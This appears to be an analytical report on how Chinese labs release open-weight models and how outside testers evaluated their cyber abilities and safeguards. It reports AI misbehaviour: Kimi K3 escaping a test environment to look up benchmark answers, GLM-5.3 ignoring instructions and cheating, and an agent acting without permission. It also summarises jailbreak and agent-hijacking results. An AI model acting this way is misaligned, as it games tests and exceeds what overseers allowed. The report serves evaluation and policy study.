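Engineering probably explains some of the delay. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and other companies need suitable software to run a model that large. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights together with a technical report, software for running the model across many chips, and tools for operating agents at scale. Preparing all this could easily take a couple of weeks, and Moonshot did not need to keep the finished model from its own customers in the meantime.

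Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so it should have needed less new work, but the two models may differ more than that suggests. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026) says that K3 uses about 50 billion of its parameters at a time. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives about 104 billion for K3.1 Pro and reports that Huawei has announced software support for running the model on its chips. Unless the two outlets counted differently, other companies had to adapt their software again.

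**Marketing** is also a plausible motive. For eleven days, anyone who wanted to use K3 had to use Moonshot's service, and Moonshot got press coverage for the launch and again for the weights. It also got early credit for openness. On 18 July, nine days before anyone could download K3, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called it the world's largest open-source model.

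The new export rules can't be the main reason for the gap. K3.1 Pro is large enough to fall under them, but K3 had the same gap in July, three months before the registration requirement existed.

Safety may have been a side benefit. Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly examined K3's hacking abilities before its open release, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If they had found something alarming, Moonshot would have had a few days to reconsider a step that nobody could reverse, though whether it would have done so is unknown.

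Eleven days is also little time to find an agentic model's problems. In August, after the weights were public, K3 drew scrutiny because it had escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Moonshot could make the eleven-day gap between launching a model and releasing its weights more useful with little extra work. It could say before launch which findings would delay the weights, and report afterwards what it had found. Outsiders would then know that the release of the weights depended on those findings, even if the gap stayed the same length.

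### Making a model worse at hacking

Moonshot took its clearest precaution with K3.1 Pro during training, before the gap began. According to Maier's summary of the company's account, the model steadily improved at finding and exploiting software flaws as it went through more of its later training. The company traced the improvement to security-related material in the general data for *mid-training* (a stage between the first training on a huge body of text and the final refinement) and to a set of security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises.

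Moonshot removed the security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then measured the effect with an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, with the usual protections switched on. It has three attempts at each task to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

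| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open weights) | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its 57-percentage-point improvement over K3. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as the one Moonshot published three months earlier.

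It seems hard to train a model to be excellent at coding but poor at hacking. Much of the hacking skill came with the general coding ability that Moonshot wanted to keep and that its customers pay for. A lab would probably have to give up some of that ability to bring the hacking score down to K3's level.

The cuts look more useful when K3.1 Pro is compared with other models. By Moonshot's count, the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash on this test, but the released version does worse. If the numbers are right, an attacker who wants an open model for this job gains nothing from K3.1 Pro. Under DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, which compares a new model with the strongest open one, the released version's result on this test would put it in the least demanding tier for cyber risk, while the uncut version would have needed approval from an ethics committee.

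Moonshot used a different standard, saying that open weights shouldn't extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This limit rises whenever a closed lab releases a stronger model, so it would allow open models to become extremely dangerous as long as closed ones had done so a few months earlier.

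Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, such as people who audit old code that rarely gets a security review, and that the ability should spread gradually. This is a reasonable argument against further cuts. The existing cuts presumably make K3.1 Pro less useful to those defenders too.

### Can people put the skill back?

Anyone with the weights can train the model further to try to restore what Moonshot left out. Public write-ups of old attacks would serve as training data, and practice tasks are not hard to find. The uncut version's 90.5% gives a rough idea of what a well-equipped team could recover.

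Such a team would need a lot of hardware. If K3.1 Pro's files are about as large as K3's, the weights alone would fill the memory of about twenty chips with 80 gigabytes each, and training takes far more memory. A government agency or a large company could afford it. A small criminal group probably couldn't, but it has little reason to try, since the model already solves 81% of the tasks. The group could also give the model more than three attempts, write better hints or connect it to specialised hacking tools.

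Filtering training data gives more durable protection than teaching a model to refuse, but it works best for knowledge the model can't work out from other things it learned. Hacking is a poor candidate for filtering because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Filtering might work better for the details of a biological weapon.

All these figures come from Moonshot's own test, and Maier points out that outsiders can't check the key comparison with closed models. Moonshot also had reasons to look responsible, since the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips and it wants customers abroad. Even so, companies rarely publish results for the same model with and without a safety measure. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison, which would be a good addition to any lab's model reports.

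Moonshot trained a version of its model that was better at hacking but published the weaker one. This is the clearest case among the five labs of holding back an ability from an open model for a stated safety reason. China's published standards for testing chatbots didn't require Moonshot to do this.

### Zhipu's staged release and MiniMax's thin record

The release of GLM-5.3, as Zhipu describes it, comes closest to the staged release that Zhipu's staff recommended in the framework they wrote with Concordia AI. It began in August 2026 and the weights were public by 22 October, so it took less than three months, and perhaps much less.

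If vetted researchers had access first, as the framework suggests, Zhipu's staged release could have been better than Moonshot's, because researchers can look for specific dangers that ordinary customers wouldn't report. How much it achieved depends on what the first group tested, whether Zhipu changed anything as a result, and whether a bad finding could have stopped the model from being offered for download. Without that information, outsiders have to rely on Zhipu's word.

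There is less evidence about MiniMax. It published M1 and M2 at launch, and there is no well-documented case of it delaying a model or removing an ability for safety reasons. It may take precautions that it doesn't publicise.

### What the labs have promised

Zhipu and MiniMax signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot didn't sign.

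Zhipu missed the deadline. More than a year after the Paris summit, it told the Future of Life Institute in a survey for the 2026 safety index that it had not yet published an official framework. The framework with Concordia AI is advice to the industry, not a promise by the company.

In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, launched a set of safety commitments, which DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have signed. The Future of Life Institute quotes a version updated in July 2025. The signatories agree to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams, look for poisoned training data and monitor the hardware and software their systems run on. One clause covers published models and calls for "appropriate security and safety measures for open-source initiatives".

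That clause would matter a great deal if somebody defined "appropriate", but the passages the institute quotes set no thresholds and don't name a result that should stop a release. A lab could probably keep this promise by taking almost any precaution. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as generic.

| Lab | Signed in Seoul | Own policy on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | Published a summary in December 2026 |
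| Alibaba | No | None by June 2026 |
| Zhipu | Yes | None by June 2026 |
| MiniMax | Yes | None by mid-2026 |
| Moonshot | No | A stated limit on hacking ability in open models, October 2026 |

Signing the Seoul commitments has been a poor predictor of what the labs did next. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the only two of the five that have since published something specific, never signed.

### What the labs disclose about safety

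Companies can also show caution in their model reports, but the Chinese labs have published little there. DeepSeek published safety figures for R1 eight months after releasing the weights, and Alibaba described its safety work on Qwen4-Max only in general terms. Moonshot's section on hacking is unusual because it appeared on launch day, before the weights, and included an unflattering result.

Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center has at least ten technical staff and works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers that detect harmful requests or answers. Much of this work protects only Zhipu's own service.

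Zhipu also told the institute that it had released the same version of its latest flagship that went through the final safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they had made further changes after testing. This is a point in Zhipu's favour, especially because the model is open and Zhipu can't recall it.

### How outside graders score them

The institute's index of July 2026 is the latest independent scoring of these practices. Zhipu's D-minus and DeepSeek's F were both down from a D in the previous edition, in winter 2025. The overall grades hide a pattern in the separate subjects:

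| Subject | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Best of nine companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |

The three labs did best on current harms, which includes how models score on public safety tests and how companies handle incidents. Zhipu and Alibaba both scored higher than Meta in this category. Reviewers credited Alibaba with properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

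All three labs failed risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release and rewards for people who report flaws. This is roughly what one would expect from companies that prepare for the state's filing and do little beyond it. The institute similarly wrote that their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". So, as far as the public record showed, the labs' own checks were also weak for dangers that the published Chinese standards don't test for.

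Six of the nine companies failed on existential safety, which means preparing for AI that humans might lose control of, and the best grade was a D-plus. Zhipu failed even though its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. None of the other eight companies' leaders had signed it. The panel gave Zhang little credit for signing, probably because a signature doesn't change how Zhipu tests its models.

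The index doesn't grade Moonshot or MiniMax, and it came out before Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro, Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's risk policy. The next edition should show whether these actions earn a grade above D.

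## What did independent tests find after release?

Since January 2025, government institutes, security companies and research groups have tested many of the leading Chinese models, usually within a few weeks of release. They generally found that the models trailed the best American ones at hacking and that their safeguards did little to stop a determined user. Some labs have handled later models more carefully. No lab is known to have withdrawn or held back a model because of an outside test.

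These tests measure three things, which news reports often mix up:

- *Capability* is what the model can do when it tries, such as how far it gets in a simulated attack on a company network.
- *Refusal* is how often the model declines a harmful request, whether the user asks directly or uses a jailbreak.
- *Removal* is how much work it takes someone who has the weights to strip the refusals out.

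Refusals matter most on a hosted service. Once the weights are public, capability becomes the more important figure.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its successors in 2025

The best-known early test, now mostly of historical interest, took place in the month of R1's launch. Researchers at the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and used an automated program to search for a jailbreak for each. The program found one for every prompt, and the test cost less than $50.

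Cisco compared R1 with models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to SecurityWeek. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and 36% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. But they succeeded 96% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1, also an open-weight model, according to Futurism. A sample of 50 is too small to distinguish that rate from R1's 100%. R1 was therefore about as easy to jailbreak as a prominent American open model, and both were much easier to jailbreak than the best closed models.

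Cisco suggested that R1's low-cost training methods might have damaged its safety. The test can't show this, because it compared finished models, not training methods, and Meta did not train Llama on a small budget. Cisco sells protective software for AI systems, and its post recommended that businesses use third-party guardrails.

In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published a broader evaluation. It compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (the May 2025 update of R1) and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights. The results therefore describe how the models would perform if a company hosted them itself, without the filter on DeepSeek's servers.

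R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, but under a common jailbreak it still complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek released this version about four months after Cisco's test, so it had time to respond.

CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked users' passwords. These attacks harm the model's user, so nobody has a reason to remove protection against them from a downloaded copy. A lab that trains in this protection before release protects everyone who later hosts the model in good faith.

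CAISI's next report, on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, came out in December 2025 and covered capability and censorship but not refusals. CAISI found the model only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. The two tied at 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. The same table of results shows that R1's May update raised its Cybench score from 16.7% to 35.5%.

K2 Thinking echoed about 26% of Communist Party talking points when CAISI asked about them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The state's tests look most closely at a model's political answers in Chinese. Training for those tests may therefore remain in the published weights, though Chinese training text could produce the same pattern. If the tests are the cause, the filing requirement does shape published weights, but on the subjects that officials test.

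### How far behind? Three answers for DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5.

CAISI's method borrows from school exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question, and estimates an ability θ for the model and a difficulty δ for the task. The chance that the model solves the task is:

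p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model that solves hard tasks gets a high θ, even if other models attempted slightly different tasks. CAISI then checks when American models reached the same level. On this scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4's.

The result depends on which tasks are tested. CAISI included tasks that developers couldn't have seen in advance, and V4 did worse on these. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, so it didn't select them for V4's low scores. The five-month gap that Britain's AISI found for V4 Pro covered only short hacking tasks, and the model was more than seven months behind on a long simulated attack. For a release decision, knowing the gap in one dangerous skill is more useful than knowing an average that includes school mathematics.

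In May, the American research organisation FAR.AI tested whether V4 Pro refuses harmful requests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request related to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. FAR.AI then tried three kinds of jailbreak, which took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work and succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The jailbreaks only slightly reduced the model's usefulness on biology, chemistry and coding tasks.

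FAR.AI ran all of these tests through DeepSeek's official API, so DeepSeek could have filtered the requests, banned the account or changed the model. No such measure stopped the attack. The quickest jailbreak had been posted on social media for the previous model, V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4 Pro. DeepSeek may not have known about the post, but a company that wants to learn from real use has to look for such warnings, and this one was freely available.

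### Chinese testers

China also has independent testers, who look for dangers that the published filing standards leave out. The Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes a risk analysis of leading models. The February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers the spread of AI agents and five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and persuasion.

The laboratory's framework has two thresholds. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger protection and a controlled release, and one that crosses a red line should not go ahead. In its first analysis, in 2025, the laboratory found that no recent leading model had crossed a red line. Whether a model crosses a line depends on where the laboratory sets it, and the laboratory also trains its own models. Still, a yellow line is close to what staged release needs, because it connects a test result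 to a release decision.

Concordia AI's monitoring platform tracks 15 Chinese and foreign developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Its report on the first quarter of 2026, announced in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The report came out less than three weeks after FAR.AI's, and the two are compatible. V4 Pro's perfect record on direct requests is an improvement, but it doesn't stop anyone who looks up a jailbreak.

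Concordia AI isn't fully independent of the labs, since it wrote a risk framework with Zhipu's staff. But it has no stake in showing that American AI dominates, so it is a useful check on CAISI. It also matters that a Beijing organisation can publish unflattering comparisons of Chinese models at all. Neither Concordia AI nor the laboratory is known to have the power to stop a release.

### GLM-5.2 and the missing measurement

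Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with public weights on 16 June 2026. Three weeks later, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which separates capability from refusal with unusual care. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers.

| What CAISI measured | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking capability | 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine (a benchmark called ExploitBench) | 21%, against 38% to 57% for three closed American models |
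| Refusal of openly malicious requests | 30 requests with a stated harmful purpose, with and without public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| Refusal of hacking work with no stated motive | 10 ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
| Refusal of sensitive biology questions | Private set of questions | Refused more than other Chinese models, but fewer than American ones |
| Removal of refusals from the weights | Not tested | |

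GLM-5.2 refused users who said they were criminals and helped everyone else. Malicious users are hard for any lab to identify, because a security engineer and a thief can ask for the same code. American developers address this partly by running classifiers on their servers, but a downloaded model lacks these unless its host adds them.

CAISI also found some strengths in Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, and none of the 31 public hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded. The model held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks CAISI designed for it.

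The last row of the table is the weakest evidence. CAISI warned that people can remove an open model's refusals by editing its weights, and called its results a lower bound on how easily they could misuse the model. AISI likewise wrote that someone with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. Neither institute published figures for a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed.

The missing figure may not matter much for hacking, because AISI reported that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of open models. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering, but it complied when testers asked again, so such refusals would do little to slow an attacker. The figure matters more for biology, where GLM-5.2 did refuse some questions and a test with its safeguards removed would show what it knows. Testers would have to handle the results carefully,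 which may be one reason they seldom publish any.

### Kimi K3, tested four days before the weights came out

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities on 23 July 2026, during the eleven days between the model's launch and the release of its weights. It is the clearest case of an outside test published while a lab could still withhold its weights.

The institutes presumably reached K3 through a hosted service, since nobody could download it yet. They ran ExploitBench and "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

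| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Steps completed in the simulated attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score in this evaluation is about 3 points higher than in CAISI's report of two weeks earlier, so small differences between models on this benchmark don't mean much. The gap between K3 and the American models is far too large to be noise. K3 achieved the most serious result, making the target run any code the attacker chooses, on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20.

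However, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. A real company's network would be harder to attack, because the simulated network has no defenders or alarms, its designers deliberately built a route through it, and the testers gave K3 its first foothold. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directed it and gave it initial access.

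K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting any of this. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned. The findings didn't obviously require a delay, since K3 was well behind models that the public could already use. But K3 was also clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model at hacking, and nobody could monitor a downloaded copy. Under DeepSeek's later policy, K3's lead over GLM-5.2 would have sent it to an ethics committee. Moonshot apparently had no published rule that applied to such results.

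### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

On 14 August Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 but said it would wait two weeks to publish the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted partners had access in the meantime. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay an open release.

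Zhipu said it had added three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Two weeks of work on such protections would mostly make Zhipu's own service safer, because the first two aren't released with the weights and people can undo the third. The partners could use the time to fix flaws in their software, and those fixes would still help after the weights are released.

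The outside results came after the weights were public:

- On 17 September CAISI published its assessment. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.
- On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on.
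- On 29 October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the most it had recorded for an open model. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
- On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation in which GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported.

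In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions and cheated to get results (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The question banks that companies use for the Chinese filing wouldn't reveal this behavior.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in the view that strong models belong behind a company's own safeguards. Its comparison was also unequal, because it tested a model that anyone can download against Claude with all its protections running. This gives a fair picture of what an attacker meets in practice, but it is a poor measure of how carefully each company trained its model. The American, Israeli-founded and Japanese testers agree with Anthropic's central point that GLM-5.3 was a large step up for open models.

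### Objections to the tests

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. This work is part of the rivalry between the two countries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek evaluation as evidence of American superiority, saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. CAISI's instructions also determine what it looks for, so a weakness in a Chinese model is more likely to reach the public than the same weakness in an American one.

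CAISI's numbers look more reliable than the press release. CAISI reported that V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well. It also reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it was running their models properly. Its estimate that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind at hacking matches AISI's, though the two institutes work closely together. FAR.AI, which doesn't sell a rival model, found weaker safeguards in V4 Pro than CAISI found in GLM-5.2.

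Some American politicians distrust these tests for the opposite reason. In a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs of two congressional committees argue that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is possible, since a hidden backdoor would respond only to its trigger. But if good results can't count in a model's favour, testing can't settle the question. The argument also applies to any model whose training data is secret, including American ones.

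The choice of comparison models can change the conclusion. In Cisco's test, R1 looked far less safe than o1 but similar to Llama. CAISI switched off the American models' server-side safeguards when it measured capability and switched them on when it measured refusal. Both choices make sense for their purpose, but the second compares a model plus its filters with a model alone. Comparing open models with each other is a better way to test whether Chinese labs train their models less carefully than American ones, so gpt-oss is a better comparison than Claude.

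Perhaps the best objection is that refusals don't matter much while the models lag, since it makes little difference whether a model would refuse a dangerous task it can't do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm over open models may exceed the threat, and cites K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks.

This was a reasonable view of K3, but it is less convincing for GLM-5.3, which according to Fasano and colleagues can build complete exploits by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos could in April. A lag is useful mainly if defenders use it to fix things. They did with Mythos, which selected organisations used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models spread. They had less than five months between the announcement of Mythos and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Weak safeguards matter more as the lag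 shrinks, or as models become so dangerous that being a few months behind is no reassurance. Since users can remove the refusals from open models, a lab in that position would have to limit the capability or not publish the model.

### Did any lab change, delay or withdraw a model?

With open weights, a lab can still learn after release, either by correcting its next model or by using an outside finding to stop an upcoming release.

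The evidence that labs correct these problems in their next model is mixed. DeepSeek's record is poor, at least up to V4. Most jailbreaks still worked on R1-0528 four months after Cisco's test, and a public jailbreak for V3.2 still worked on V4 Pro. But DeepSeek promised in its December 2026 policy to test future open models without their filters, as CAISI has tested its existing ones.

Moonshot did better, publishing K3.1 Pro with cuts to its security training three months after the joint assessment found that K3's safeguards allowed hacking. But Moonshot based those cuts on its own tests and hasn't credited the outside tests.

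Zhipu's case is similar. GLM-5.2 never refused exploit work in CAISI's tests, and five weeks after CAISI reported this, Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Zhipu attributed the delay to the new model's abilities rather than to the criticism of GLM-5.2. The Future of Life Institute had already credited Zhipu in July with some meaningful systems for responding to incidents, so the company may well have delayed the release even without CAISI's report.

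Nobody appears to have used an outside finding to stop a release, and the timing makes this difficult. CAISI published its GLM-5.3 assessment 34 days after the launch, when the weights had been public for almost three weeks. Moonshot's eleven-day wait for K3 was long enough for one outside test, which covered only hacking and used few benchmarks. TechInformed notes that third parties could then run K3 on their own infrastructure, and the institutes' later work could no longer affect who had the model.

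Withdrawal is the least likely response. If Zhipu had taken down GLM-5.3's files in September, it would have admitted a mistake without undoing it. The operator of a hosted model can act on a warning the same day, but a warning about published weights mostly helps other people, such as a hospital that decides not to use the model or a software maintainer who now knows to patch faster.

A lab could benefit more from testing by giving testers the finished model before announcing a release date for the weights. If CAISI's 34 days are typical, the wait would be about a month, two to three times as long as Moonshot's or Zhipu's. Chinese labs might not want to give an unreleased model to a branch of the US Commerce Department, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Concordia AI could do much of the same work.

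## Which rules apply to products for users abroad?

A Chinese company can open a chatbot to people in Germany or Brazil without a filing, as long as the public in mainland China can't use it. The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the mainland public, and Qian notes that companies' overseas operations don't appear in the registry. The rules depend on where the users are, wherever the company is based. Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* interprets the April 2023 draft as covering any provider in the world whose service the mainland public could reach. It mentions reports that OpenAI was blocking mainland users to stay outside Chinese law. The final text keeps the draft's test and lets the CAC call for technical measures, such as blocking, against a foreign service that breaks the rules.

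A lab that wants both markets therefore has a reason to run two services, one with a filing and one without.

### Two services, two contracts

Under Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 12 November, Beijing Moonshot Technology serves people in mainland China and directs everyone else to kimi.ai, which has separate terms. Zhipu and MiniMax run their foreign products through Singapore companies.

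| Service | Company behind it | Who it is for | Mainland counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| kimi.ai | Moonshot, under separate terms | People outside the mainland | Kimi, from Beijing Moonshot Technology |
| Z.ai | Jingsheng Hengxing Technology, Singapore | Individuals, developers and businesses, who must follow local law | Zhipu's Qingyan chatbot, run from Beijing |
| Talkie (chat with AI characters) | Subsup, Singapore, for MiniMax | People outside the mainland | Xingye, run from Shanghai |

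Bigger companies also serve users abroad through foreign companies. Alibaba's workplace app DingTalk offers its AI agents through a Singapore company, according to its *Wukong Terms of Service* (2026). For its WorkBuddy agent, Tencent uses a Korean company for users in South Korea and a Singapore one for everybody else. Z.ai's *Privacy Policy* lists the registered address of the company behind Z.ai as the 26th floor of International Plaza, an office tower in Singapore. Tencent's Singapore company is on the 21st floor of the same building. An address like this identifies the other party to the contract, but it doesn't show where the engineers work or who decides on a release.

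The two markets also have different rules for users, as a comparison of Kimi's mainland terms with Z.ai's *Terms of Use* (2026) shows:

| Subject | Kimi in mainland China | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Users must not undermine national religious policies | Users must not undermine freedom of religion |
| National interest | Users must not damage national honour or interests | Users must not harm the national interests of any country |
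| Politics | Users must not deny the deeds of heroes and martyrs, among other bans | Users must not generate content for political campaigns |

Some of the differences may come from the habits of the two companies' lawyers. But the mainland bans follow Chinese content law closely, and Zhipu, also a Chinese company, wrote quite different rules for users abroad.

Moonshot's mainland terms also allow it to remind people how long they have been chatting, warn them about over-reliance and restrict their spending, in line with Chinese rules on AI that imitates a person. Those rules don't protect American teenagers on Talkie, whose protection depends on American law and MiniMax's choices.

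### Do companies launch abroad first?

Bit Wise raised the possibility that some companies launch abroad while they wait for a filing at home. MiniMax's early history fits this. It launched Talkie abroad in the summer of 2023, was among the first companies to get a filing accepted at the end of that August, and launched Xingye in China in September. This order doesn't prove that the filing caused the wait, since Chinese users pay little for chatbots and MiniMax had good commercial reasons to start elsewhere.

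The five labs have less reason to do this now. They already have filings, which apparently cover new models too, so Moonshot could open K3.1 Pro to users in Europe and China on the same day in October. A February 2026 headline on DoNews' *Kimi* page reported that Kimi's overseas revenue had passed its domestic revenue, so Moonshot would launch abroad promptly even if China had no filing requirement. If the requirement pushes any labs abroad, they are probably newcomers that don't have a filing yet.

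### Manus

Manus, the AI agent that Meta tried to buy, is the extreme case because almost the whole company left China. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces its history. The developer, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in April 2022, set up a Singapore company around 2023, and released Manus to invited users in March 2025. The agent ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China, so a mainland version would have needed a different model.

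Manus had about 120 employees in China before it laid some of them off and moved its core engineers to Singapore that summer, according to AI在线's *Manus AI Official Website and Social Media Undergo Changes*. By December 2025 it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of over $100 million. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta.

China's planning agency blocked Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus on 27 April 2026, although Manus was a Singaporean company on paper. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported that the agency announced this in a one-line statement that didn't name Meta. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls the decision the first publicly confirmed use of China's foreign investment review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

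The agency gave no reasons, so lawyers have had to infer them. Chambers emphasizes the word "project". Officials prohibited the foreign acquisition of the Manus project without mentioning shares in any particular company, so they could treat the early work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale as one continuous matter. Chinese law also covers foreign investment made "indirectly", and in early 2025 the founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of the Beijing company. On this reading, a company whose team and technology came from China can't escape the review by changing its place of registration. It is unclear how strong the connection to China must be, and the parties can't appeal.

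Singapore didn't object to China blocking the Meta-Manus deal. Its national development minister said that a company's home country decides whether it may relocate, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

Separating the two companies took months. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported that Meta had barred Manus from its internal data systems since the start of June. On 11 August, Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete the data some users had generated since the day of the sale, and gave them 12 days to back it up.

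By October Manus had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). It was also hiring for 17 jobs, all in Beijing. 凤凰网's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (2026) reported that Manus was assembling a product team for the mainland and working with Chinese model developers, although it had released version 2.0 for users abroad in late September. If Manus opens a mainland version on a Chinese model that has a filing, it will probably only need to register the application.

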